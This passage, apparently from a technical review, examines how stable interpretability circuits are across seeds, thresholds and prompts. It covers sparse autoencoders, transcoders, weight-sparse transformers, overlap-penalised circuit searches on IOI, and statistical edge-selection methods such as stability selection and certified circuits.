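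Two training runs can produce different dictionaries even with the same L0. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched each feature to its closest counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

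Earlier results suggested that SAEs depend less on the random seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE. In their own tests, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

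They also found that raising k reduced the overlap between seeds. Choosing L0 by how well the features reproduce could therefore favour the low values at which features mix concepts, since a dictionary can repeat the same errors across seeds.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

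The unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones to make the comparison fair, and removing them still did much less harm. As a group, the unstable features covered a similar region of activation space in each run, so runs with different seeds seem to divide the same region in different ways. A circuit that keeps only features with large effects might therefore be more stable than the dictionary as a whole, though an average over ordinary text doesn't show which features matter for a particular task.

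For transcoders, stability seems to depend heavily on whether a feature copies a neuron. The table separates neuron features from the rest, using counts from Shabalin and Piotrowski.

| Dictionary size | Features with a match in another seed | Neuron features with a match | Other features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 of 8,100 | 2,200 of about 24,000 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 of 11,500 | 11,500 of about 1 million |

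In both dictionaries, over 90% of the features that match a neuron recur with another seed. Among the other features, about 9% recur in the smaller dictionary and about 1% in the larger one. A node that matches a neuron is therefore much more likely to exist in a graph built with another seed. In the larger dictionary, recurring features are active more often than most, so they make up about 2% of the dictionary but 14% of all feature activations. Counting features in the larger dictionary therefore overstates how much of a typical graph would change. In the smaller dictionary, both shares are about 30%.

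### Tracing the change into the circuit

In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which use SAE features as nodes. Their method keeps the features whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a node threshold, then applies a separate edge threshold to the connections between them. The SAE's training fixes the features before either threshold is applied. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say that such circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

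Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examines how an SAE's settings and seed affect the graph. Li's graphs connect the features of an SAE at one layer to those of an SAE at the next. With TopK SAEs, k acts as a hidden cutoff because a standard attribution graph includes only features that are active before an intervention.

Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention raises the third score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second, and its strength jumps from 0 to 3.1. A standard graph predicts no change in the third feature. If k were 3, the third feature would already be active, and the graph would correctly predict a change of 0.2.

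Such replacements are common. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs, Li found that removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair, the standard graph predicted the new strengths with a median error of 0.74, relative to the size of the true change. Applying the TopK rule again after adding the predicted changes cut this error to 0.12. In a pair of SAEs without a TopK rule, the standard graph's error was 0.075.

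The correction improved predictions of feature strengths but not of the model's output. On subject–verb agreement, the corrected strengths predicted the change in logit difference with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Many jumps at the cutoff therefore change the SAE's description of the activation much more than they change the model's output.

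Li then compared the graphs from SAEs trained with different seeds on Pythia-70M, using two ways to translate features between seeds. One pairs each feature with at most one feature from the other seed, and the other describes it as a combination of several. The score is 1 if the translated graph matches exactly and 0 if it does no better than an empty graph.

| What is compared | Score |
|---|---|
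| Whole graph, one-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| Whole graph, combinations of features | 0.57 |
| Active features only, using all features from the other seed | 0.85 |
| Active features only, using only active features from the other seed | 0.47 |

The last row is closest to comparing two ordinary attribution graphs. Most of the drop from 0.85 comes from features just below the other SAE's cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, whereas adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. The two SAEs therefore contain much of the same information about connections, but their activity cutoffs exclude different parts of it.

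This is direct evidence that training seeds affect graphs as well as features. But the study compares all the connections between two adjacent layers of a small model, not pruned circuits for a task, and it uses k = 32 for every seed. The effect of L0 on a finished circuit seems largely untested. A direct test would be to train several dictionaries at different values of L0, apply the same pruning rule to each, and check whether the resulting circuits support the same explanation.

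### Training the model with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues make the model itself sparse instead of learning a dictionary. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Nodes in these circuits are individual neurons and channels, and edges are the nonzero weights between them.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained masks to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes, then looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. They used mean ablation, replacing each deleted node's activation with its average over the training data.

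The usual target is a loss of 0.15, or a geometric mean probability of about 86% on the right answer across prompts. A target of 0.05 would require about 95%. Gao and colleagues could make circuits as accurate as they liked by keeping more edges, so a circuit's size is hard to interpret without its target loss.

The comparison between models is more robust because it doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15 as the target loss. At every target loss in the sweep, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training data.

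Part of the advantage may come from how the study counts edges. Pruning removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. If 20 channels all feed into 20 neurons, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a sparse model with only one in ten of those weights nonzero has 40. Two circuits can therefore differ 16-fold in edges but much less in nodes, although fewer edges still make a circuit easier to follow.

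The pruning algorithm's settings also affect the measured circuit size. Gao and colleagues retuned them for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. Early runs usually gave poor results. The algorithm also left in some unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. The reported sizes are the smallest this search found, and a better search might find smaller ones.

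The resulting string-closing circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. A circuit for counting nested brackets had 7 nodes and 4 edges. It averages a bracket signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made those mistakes, which is good evidence for the explanation, and this evidence doesn't depend on the target loss.

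Greater weight sparsity made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and the model more capable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes only the attention in an existing GPT-2 model sparse. This cut the time to compute an attribution graph from hours to minutes, because most connections between token positions are known in advance to be zero.

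### Whether sparse models use one circuit per task

Small circuits would be more useful if a model used the same one however a prompt is worded. In ordinary models, Wu and colleagues had found separate circuits for different prompt templates. They then tested whether sparse training forces a model to merge them. They ran their CEAP method on the models that Gao and colleagues released, using two Python tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and telling "else" from "elif".

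As the number of nonzero weights fell, with all other settings fixed, the average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates rose substantially. The overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, to a level comparable with the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. This suggests that sparsity did not merge only the circuits that perform the same task.

Wu and colleagues suggest that sparser models may reuse the same components for unrelated purposes. Chance could also contribute, because circuits of the same size will share more edges if zero weights leave fewer working edges to choose from. For example, two random circuits of 500 edges have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.03 when drawn from 10,000 working edges and 0.14 when drawn from 2,000.

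The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates, and Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that sparsity fixes this. Because the experiment covered only two tasks, it can't rule out that sparsity merges some of the circuits. But it shows that a circuit of a dozen nodes, found on one set of prompts, may not be the one the model uses when the same task appears in another form.

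## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

When two discovery runs return different edges, the model may have two mechanisms for the task, or the runs may have found different parts of the same mechanism. Measuring overlap can't settle which is true, so researchers have to test what the different circuits do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components in five models. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while one of them, EAP-IG, gave circuits with an index of 0.56 for two different tasks. This is probably partly because EAP-IG favours MLP blocks, which made up over 93% of its circuits in the two Gemma-2 models.

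### Searching for a second circuit on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for unrelated subgraphs of GPT-2 small that can each do the same task. (They are not the Chen group behind PIE.) They used DiscoGP, a mask method similar to Edge Pruning that sets every removed edge to zero. Each edge e has a trained value l_e, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Once a search has found a set of edges R, the next search minimises

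L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap,

where

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all edges, and
L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges in R.

The fidelity term rewards a subgraph for doing the task, and the completeness term penalises it if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. The overlap term is a second sparsity penalty that applies only to edges already used. The two sparsity penalties total at most λ_s/|E| for a new edge and (λ_s + λ_o)/|E| for a used one, so the search reuses an edge only if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty.

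On IOI, this produced two subgraphs with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each picks the right name on every prompt, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Removing either one from the full model lowers accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between the two names.

The paper describes 4.1% as "close to the overlap expected by chance". The chance formula predicts that random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an index of 1.9%, and random variation would rarely move the count by more than 20. The real pair shares twice as many edges as expected, even though the search penalised shared edges. On the eight other tasks, the index was between 5.1% and 11.0%. The average circuit sizes in the paper imply chance levels of 0.6% to 1.6% for these tasks, so although the subgraphs are very different, their overlaps are roughly 4 to 10 times chance.

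Without the penalty, pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed shared between 18.5% and 26.4% of their combined edges. On IOI, two such runs had 897 and 971 edges and shared 292, compared with about 27 expected by chance. An ordinary search therefore tends strongly to select certain edges, either because they matter more to the model's computation or because gradient descent finds them more easily. Adding the penalty shows that the search can succeed without most of these edges, which comparing a few seeds would not have revealed.

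### Twenty runs on the same task

Chen's group then ran the IOI search 20 times with each method.

| | Seeds only | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges found in all 20 runs | 20 | 11 |
| Edges found in at least one run | 6,560 | 7,382 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs don't converge on a common core. But adding runs can only shrink the set of edges common to all of them and enlarge the set found at least once. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The runs vary a great deal, but within a limited part of the network. Twenty random circuits of 987 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 15,000 edges, more than twice as many as the real runs did.

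The index of 4.1% may also be unusually low for this method. The first two runs in the penalised series share 213 edges, which gives an index of 12.9%.

Other discovery methods also return several circuits for one task. When ACDC was run with τ fixed at 0.00398 and only the order in which it visited heads within a layer changed, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. This is the order dependence expected from the two-edge example.

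With Edge Pruning, the result depended on the training loss. The lowest index between two IOI circuits was 0.34 when the masks were trained to match the model's whole output distribution (KL divergence), and 0.064 when they were trained only to favour the right name. Chen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence makes the method look stable because it keeps edges that preserve the model's general output. Another reading is that a stricter test leaves fewer acceptable circuits. Either way, the claim that many circuits can do IOI partly reflects how little the accuracy test requires.

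The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M, although the IOI subgraphs there were only about 80% accurate.

### The three-edge subgraph

Chen's group intersected the edge sets of many IOI subgraphs and obtained a set of 11 edges with over 90% accuracy. They then searched its subsets and found three edges that give the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. These edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

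Head 10.7 is one of the negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name in the intact model. When it works alone, it could favour the correct name instead. Its query and key inputs are zero, so it can't tell positions apart and should attend to all of them equally. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so if the head suppresses the names it reads, it would suppress "John" about twice as strongly, leaving "Mary" ahead. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the subgraph solves the task by a shortcut that the intact model may not use.

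Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is essential. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowers it to about 31%, so the model depends heavily on the edges in combination. This drop is surprising because the edges form a single chain, and removing one already breaks it. The second removal must lower accuracy through other routes.

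When the researchers barred all three edges from the search, DiscoGP found no subgraph with over 80% accuracy on mixed IOI prompts. With the edges still barred, it did find sparse, working subgraphs when they searched separately on prompts that name the recipient first and prompts that name the giver first. A sparse subgraph therefore doesn't need the three edges to handle either form of the prompt alone, but apparently needs them to handle both. An edge may thus be essential for a mixed dataset without being essential for any single template in it.

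### Whether the model uses these subgraphs

In the IOI circuit, backup heads take over when someone disables the main name-copying heads, which is a well-established case of redundancy. Researchers have seen similar compensation after ablating other important heads or whole layers, and they call it the hydra effect. Chen and colleagues say their subgraphs differ from these cases because the subgraphs are "already present and active during standard model operation".

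Their experiments show only that each subgraph can pick the right name when all other edges are set to zero, a state the network never enters on ordinary text. The optimiser selects edges that work in that state, so it can find combinations that have a different effect, or none, when the other 96% of the network is running. The three-edge subgraph would be an example if the explanation suggested above is right.

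The completeness test also counts against two independent routes. Call the two IOI subgraphs A and B. If the intact model could use either one, removing A should leave B working, because 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges are still there. Yet accuracy falls to about 46%. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The 96 shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, which would mean they have a common core after all.
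- B works only when the rest of the network is set to zero.
- Setting over a thousand edges to zero damages the network in general.

Running circuit B without the edges it shares with A would test the first possibility, and removing a random set of edges as large as A would test the third. The evidence of redundancy is stronger for backup heads, since the behaviour survives when the main heads are disabled.

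### A theoretical argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several circuits for one task. It has three steps:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the range of possible sums into small cells of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, so their effects differ by at most δ. If there are enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have low overlap.
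3. Suppose the model's top answer leads by at least γ on every prompt. A circuit whose logits are all within γ/2 of the model's then gives the same answers.

The second step depends on a count. If every circuit has s edges chosen from E, no edge contributes more than B to any logit, and the test involves D output numbers in total, the number of cells is at most about

(2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ.

Two circuits must share a cell if there are more possible circuits than cells. The number of circuits with s of the E edges is E!/(s!(E − s)!). In the proof, each head and MLP block has a single edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most about 2¹⁵² circuits of any one size. With ten cells per output number, two of these circuits are guaranteed to share a cell for only about 45 numbers, such as one logit difference for each of 45 prompts. Counting 1,158-edge circuits in the 32,491-edge graph raises the limit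 to roughly 2,000 numbers. Both limits would be lower if the two circuits also had to share few edges.

A larger gap is that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other but may both match the model poorly. The theorem derives faithfulness from the assumption that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what one would want to prove.

The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful when pruning removes 96% of the edges. It fails in the earlier two-edge example, where removing both edges together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The proof also leaves out the model's normalisation layers. The argument makes it unsurprising that many circuits can pass a modest test, but the evidence that GPT-2 small actually contains them comes from the experiments.

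### The same task with common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts for their copying task without changing the task itself. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, matched word lengths across bands, and added a control condition that mixes all four bands in their natural proportions. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using three independent sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and keeping ACDC's τ fixed within each model.

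The table shows how similar the circuits were, and how much accuracy rose when the researchers added the rest of a band's edges to the edges common to all five conditions.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on same band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
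| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated runs on one band. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on a band. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on another run's test prompts as on their own.

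Edges found with rare words also helped almost as much on common words, and vice versa, while adding the same number of random edges gained at most 2.8 points. Bayat Makou's group describes the added edges as specific to one band. But the gains equal the gap between the common edges and the full circuits, so the test seems to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those shared with some other bands. It therefore shows that whole circuits transfer well, but is weaker evidence about edges unique to one band.

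The unique edges add almost nothing to accuracy, and only 1% to 2% of them recur in all three runs. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits. In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all five recover only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, so requiring an edge to appear in every condition discards most of what the circuits share. This is another reason not to conclude much from the small intersections that Chen's group found across 20 runs.

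The common core also includes the heads expected for copying. Researchers already knew that some heads attend to the previous token and that others, called induction heads, use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that show the induction pattern belong to the common core.

Circuits transferred less well from common words to rare words than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, but using a common-word circuit to explain copying in general would still leave out edges that matter for rare words.

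A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found high transfer. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on that task, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

### What the transfer tests can detect

A transfer test measures whether a circuit gives the right answers on new prompts. Two circuits that reach the same answers by different methods would both pass, so transfer alone can't show that there is only one mechanism.

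Bayat Makou's group also ran interchange interventions, which don't depend on the ACDC circuits. They took the residual stream at the final token of one prompt, put it into the model's run on another prompt, and checked whether the output followed the first prompt. In models of 160M parameters and above, it did in at least 94% of cases. The rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between prompt pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands.

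These figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in the 160M and 410M models and fairly late in the larger ones. By then the model may have nearly finished computing its answer. A late swap would transfer that answer regardless of how the model had reached it, so the result is better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share the steps before it. Predictions also settled later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words.

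Ten small transformers were trained on a task with two rules to check that the tests could detect separate mechanisms. One cue word meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads mainly impaired copying, while ablating MLP blocks mainly impaired the memorised answers.

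In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the pipeline can detect a real difference. But the two rules require different answers to otherwise identical prompts, so a circuit for one rule is bound to fail on the other. This control therefore doesn't show that the transfer test could distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer.

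The transfer test can also miss small effects. Depending on the model, a same-band advantage must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The measured advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think it comes from resample ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which would make an advantage hard to detect. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. The data rule out strong specialisation by word frequency, but a weak form remains possible.

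The tests also examine only connections between whole components, so they would not distinguish two bands that use the same edge at different token positions, or different features within the same head.

Changing the form of the prompt can produce much larger differences than changing word frequency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for variants of the same task. Only 43 of 136 circuit pairs transferred in both directions. For some pairs, including IOI variants in all three models tested, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. The paper compared circuits at a fixed size, so some failures may reflect incomplete circuits rather than different mechanisms. Still, "many circuits, one mechanism" may hold for changes in wording but not for changes in sentence structure.

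### Stable steering from unstable edges

*CircuitSteer* provides a different kind of functional test. It builds a steering vector for each layer by averaging the directions of a circuit's SAE features in that layer. Researchers add these vectors to the residual stream to make a behaviour such as toxicity less likely.

When the researchers drew a new sample of example prompts, many of the circuits' edges changed. The steering vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, and their effect on behaviour hardly changed. Averaging explains much of this, because replacing one feature with another that has a similar direction changes the edges but barely changes the average.

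The method's thresholds seemed to matter just as little, partly because the method keeps only the top 30 edges that pass them. In Gemma-2-2B, raising one cutoff from 0.02 to 0.15 cut the number of eligible edges from 3,105 to 23, but over much of that range the final circuit stayed the same. The reduction in toxicity went from 0.051 to 0.074. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the strictest cutoff left just 6 edges, and the reduction fell from 0.097 to 0.032.

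The vectors also depend on the comparison prompts, in which the model does not show the target behaviour. For sycophancy, another sample of the same kind of prompts gave an edge index of 0.20 and a cosine similarity of 0.45, and the effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014. When ordinary text replaced the multiple-choice questions, the effect disappeared. Unstable edges were harmless in some of these experiments but not in others.

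Even a perfectly stable steering vector would show only that the circuits point to a similar way of changing the behaviour, not that the model uses any of the selected edges to produce it.

### Several valid explanations in toy networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough to check every candidate circuit, which ruled out the possibility, always present in large models, that a better search would find the true circuit. They looked for explanations in two ways.

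The first method was to list every subgraph that reproduces the network's outputs and try to assign a logic gate to each neuron in those subgraphs. The second was to start from a known algorithm and look for groups of neurons that match its intermediate steps. A match counts as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

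Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several subgraphs reproduced the network without error, and a single subgraph could have several consistent interpretations. More than one algorithm matched the same network perfectly, and the same algorithm could match it in several places.

XOR shows why the last two results matter. It can be computed as "x₁ or x₂, but not both", with an OR gate and an AND gate as intermediate steps, or as "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁", with different steps. Both methods give identical outputs, so testing outputs can't tell them apart. More surprisingly, the study found that competing algorithms can pass even tests of the intermediate steps.

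These networks are tiny, and fewer explanations may fit a large language model doing a varied task. But the researchers checked every candidate, so they found several incompatible explanations because the criteria allow them, not because the search was poor.

### Two readings of the same instability

One interpretation is that edge-level instability is harmless because the circuits share a function. The best evidence for this comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits transfer broadly and share a core that includes the expected copying heads. This interpretation applies to claims about what a circuit can do and, if there is separate evidence about the intermediate steps, which algorithm it uses. For example, a researcher can say that a few hundred edges are enough to copy a word, even if the next run would return a different few hundred.

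On the other reading, the instability defeats any claim to have found *the* mechanism, whether the claim is that the listed edges are the ones the model uses, that each of them is necessary, or that no other circuit would do. The overlap-penalised searches and the toy networks both support this reading. Very different circuits can pass the usual tests, so passing them doesn't establish that a circuit is unique.

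The two readings are compatible if each is limited to the claims it can support. The XOR networks show that equal outputs don't prove a shared algorithm, so the harmless reading goes too far if it relies on them as proof. The other reading goes too far if it is used to conclude that the model itself has many independent mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of variation: an unstable search, several small subgraphs that all pass the same test, and several independent pathways in the model. They say their results directly support the first two but don't establish the third.

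Claims about components fall between the two. Chen's two IOI subgraphs have a node index of 0.64 and an edge index of 0.04, but chance alone would give a node index of 0.54, because the subgraphs include 68% and 73% of all nodes. The evidence is stronger for the induction heads in the copying circuits, because they recur across conditions and their attention patterns fit the task.

Whether a unique explanation is necessary depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might only need to predict or control behaviour. A steering vector can meet that standard without identifying the right edges. Removing a behaviour requires more than finding a circuit sufficient to produce it, because other components may also be able to produce it, as the IOI backup heads show.

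## Voting, certificates and tests for deciding which edges to keep

A paper usually reports one circuit, even if several could serve the researcher's purpose, so researchers have to choose which edges to include. Some methods choose edges statistically, by repeating the search many times or comparing each edge with random ones. These methods make the result depend less on a single cutoff, but each has its own settings, and several still use an ordinary cutoff in every run.

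### Stability selection

The oldest of these methods comes from statistics. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, wanted to pick a few relevant variables out of thousands, such as the genes that affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium makes. For circuits, the edges would be the variables and the prompts would be the data:

1. Draw a random half of the prompts, without replacement.
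2. Run the discovery method on that half and record which edges it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every edge whose inclusion frequency reaches a vote threshold π.

CIRCUS holds a similar vote across pruning cutoffs. Resampling the data instead makes it possible to limit the expected number of false selections, V. If each run selects q of m candidate edges on average, then under certain assumptions

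E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)m).

With q = 200, π = 0.9 and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the limit is 40,000 / (0.8 × 32,491), or about 1.5 false edges.

We can derive the bound by splitting the prompts into two halves and assuming that an irrelevant edge has at most an average chance, q/m, of being selected in each. Because the halves share no prompts, the chance that it is selected in both is at most (q/m)². An edge selected in 90% of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the chance of this for an irrelevant edge is at most (q/m)²/0.8. Multiplying by the number of edges, m, gives the bound.

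| Edges selected per run (q) | Bound with π = 0.6 | Bound with π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 325 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 1,041 | 167 | 42 |

A researcher can therefore choose a vote threshold and a tolerable number of false edges, then use the formula to calculate the edge budget, q. With π = 0.9 and at most one expected false edge, q is 161. Setting the budget this way is less arbitrary than choosing 1% of the edges, but the budget may be too small for the circuit. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to hold every relevant variable. The hand-found IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and a budget of that size raises the bound to 42 expected false edges.

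Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results change little when π varies between 0.6 and 0.9 or when the sparsity penalty varies. In one test, they looked for connections among 160 genes, with 12,720 possible edges, and adjusted π to keep the bound at 30 false edges. The selected graph hardly changed over most of the penalty's range. When they shuffled the data so that the true graph had no edges, the method selected very few or no edges.

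Circuits may be more sensitive to π. Among the GPT-2 small circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared, far fewer edges would pass an 80% vote than a 30% vote. Those runs varied the method as well as the prompts, so resampling alone would probably give a smaller drop.

The original procedure can also try several cutoffs on each half and keep an edge if its frequency reaches π at any of them. This adds nothing for nested circuits, because every edge is most frequent at the loosest cutoff.

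### Where circuit edges may break the assumptions

The bound assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, that the discovery method does no worse than guessing, and that the irrelevant edges are exchangeable. Exchangeability implies that every irrelevant edge is equally likely to be selected.

Exchangeability is doubtful for circuits. The greedy rule works backwards from the output, which gives edges near the output more chances to enter the circuit. A scoring formula may also overrate certain edges on every prompt. If it overrates ten useless edges this way, all ten will survive the vote, even though the bound on useless edges is 1.5.

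It is also unclear what counts as a false edge. Most edges in a trained network probably have some effect, however small, whereas a variable in a regression can have an effect of exactly zero.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, avoid both problems by instead counting edges that the discovery method would select with probability at most θ when given half the data. If the vote threshold is π, the expected number of these edges in the final circuit is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the number in a single run. The bound doesn't need exchangeability, and it holds for any number of splits, even one.

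With θ = q/m, or 0.6% in the example, the limit is again about 1.5. If the distribution of each edge's frequency of selection in both halves has a single peak, using 50 splits lowers the limit to about 0.5. But few researchers would worry about edges that a run selects less than 0.6% of the time. If they instead want to exclude edges selected up to half the time, and such edges make up 100 of the 200 selected in each run, the basic limit is 0.5/0.8 × 100, or 62.5. The new bound needs weaker assumptions, but it guarantees much less about the edges in doubt.

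All these frequencies come from circuits found with half the prompts. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) generalises the theory to subsamples of any size, so the size becomes another setting to choose.

### When redundant edges split the vote

Voting can remove important edges when several of them do the same job. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove a version of this in *Cluster Stability Selection* for the lasso, a regression method that selects variables with an L1 penalty. When two variables are nearly identical copies of an important hidden one, the lasso tends to pick one of them at random. Each is then selected about half the time, so a vote that requires a higher frequency can drop both.

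In one simulation, ten variables were close copies of an important hidden variable, ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were irrelevant. Many of the weaker variables were selected more often than the copies, and for most model sizes stability selection predicted new data less accurately than the lasso alone.

The earlier pair of redundant edges, A and B, could cause the same failure. If a mask method keeps A in half of its runs and B in the other half, each run's circuit is faithful, but a 90% vote keeps neither edge, and the consensus circuit has a divergence of 1.0. ACDC with a fixed visiting order could return B every time, and the unanimous vote would not reveal that A works too.

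Faletto and Bien solve this by counting how often a run selects at least one member of a group. Here the group {A, B} would have a frequency of 100%. For IOI, the main name-copying heads and their backups would be a natural group, but for a new behaviour the researcher would have to find the groups first. The grouping rule is one more setting to choose, along with π, q and the size of the subsamples.

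### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a vote to guarantee stability when someone edits the dataset. They delete each example independently with probability p_del, run an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each edge or neuron then gets one of three labels:

- In, if its inclusion frequency is above the vote threshold π.
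- Out, if its inclusion frequency is below 1 − π.
- Abstain, if the frequency is anywhere between.

The certified circuit contains only the components labelled "in". With π = 0.95, it excludes an edge selected in 80% of runs, although a majority vote would keep it. The method also requires enough runs to be confident that the true frequency exceeds the threshold.

The theorem says that, with 99.9% confidence in these experiments, every "in" or "out" decision stays the same for any dataset within r edits of the original. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example, and the radius is

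r = ⌊log(1.5 − π) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For π = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, this is log(0.55)/log(0.9) = 5.67, so the radius is 5.

The formula follows from comparing the original dataset with one that differs by r edits. Random deletion removes all the differences with a probability of at least p_delʳ, and the discovery method then receives the same examples from both datasets. An edge's frequency can therefore change by at most 1 − p_delʳ. With five edits and p_del = 0.9, the change is at most 0.41, so an edge with a frequency above 0.95 stays above 0.54. With six edits, its frequency could fall to 0.48, which is below the majority threshold.

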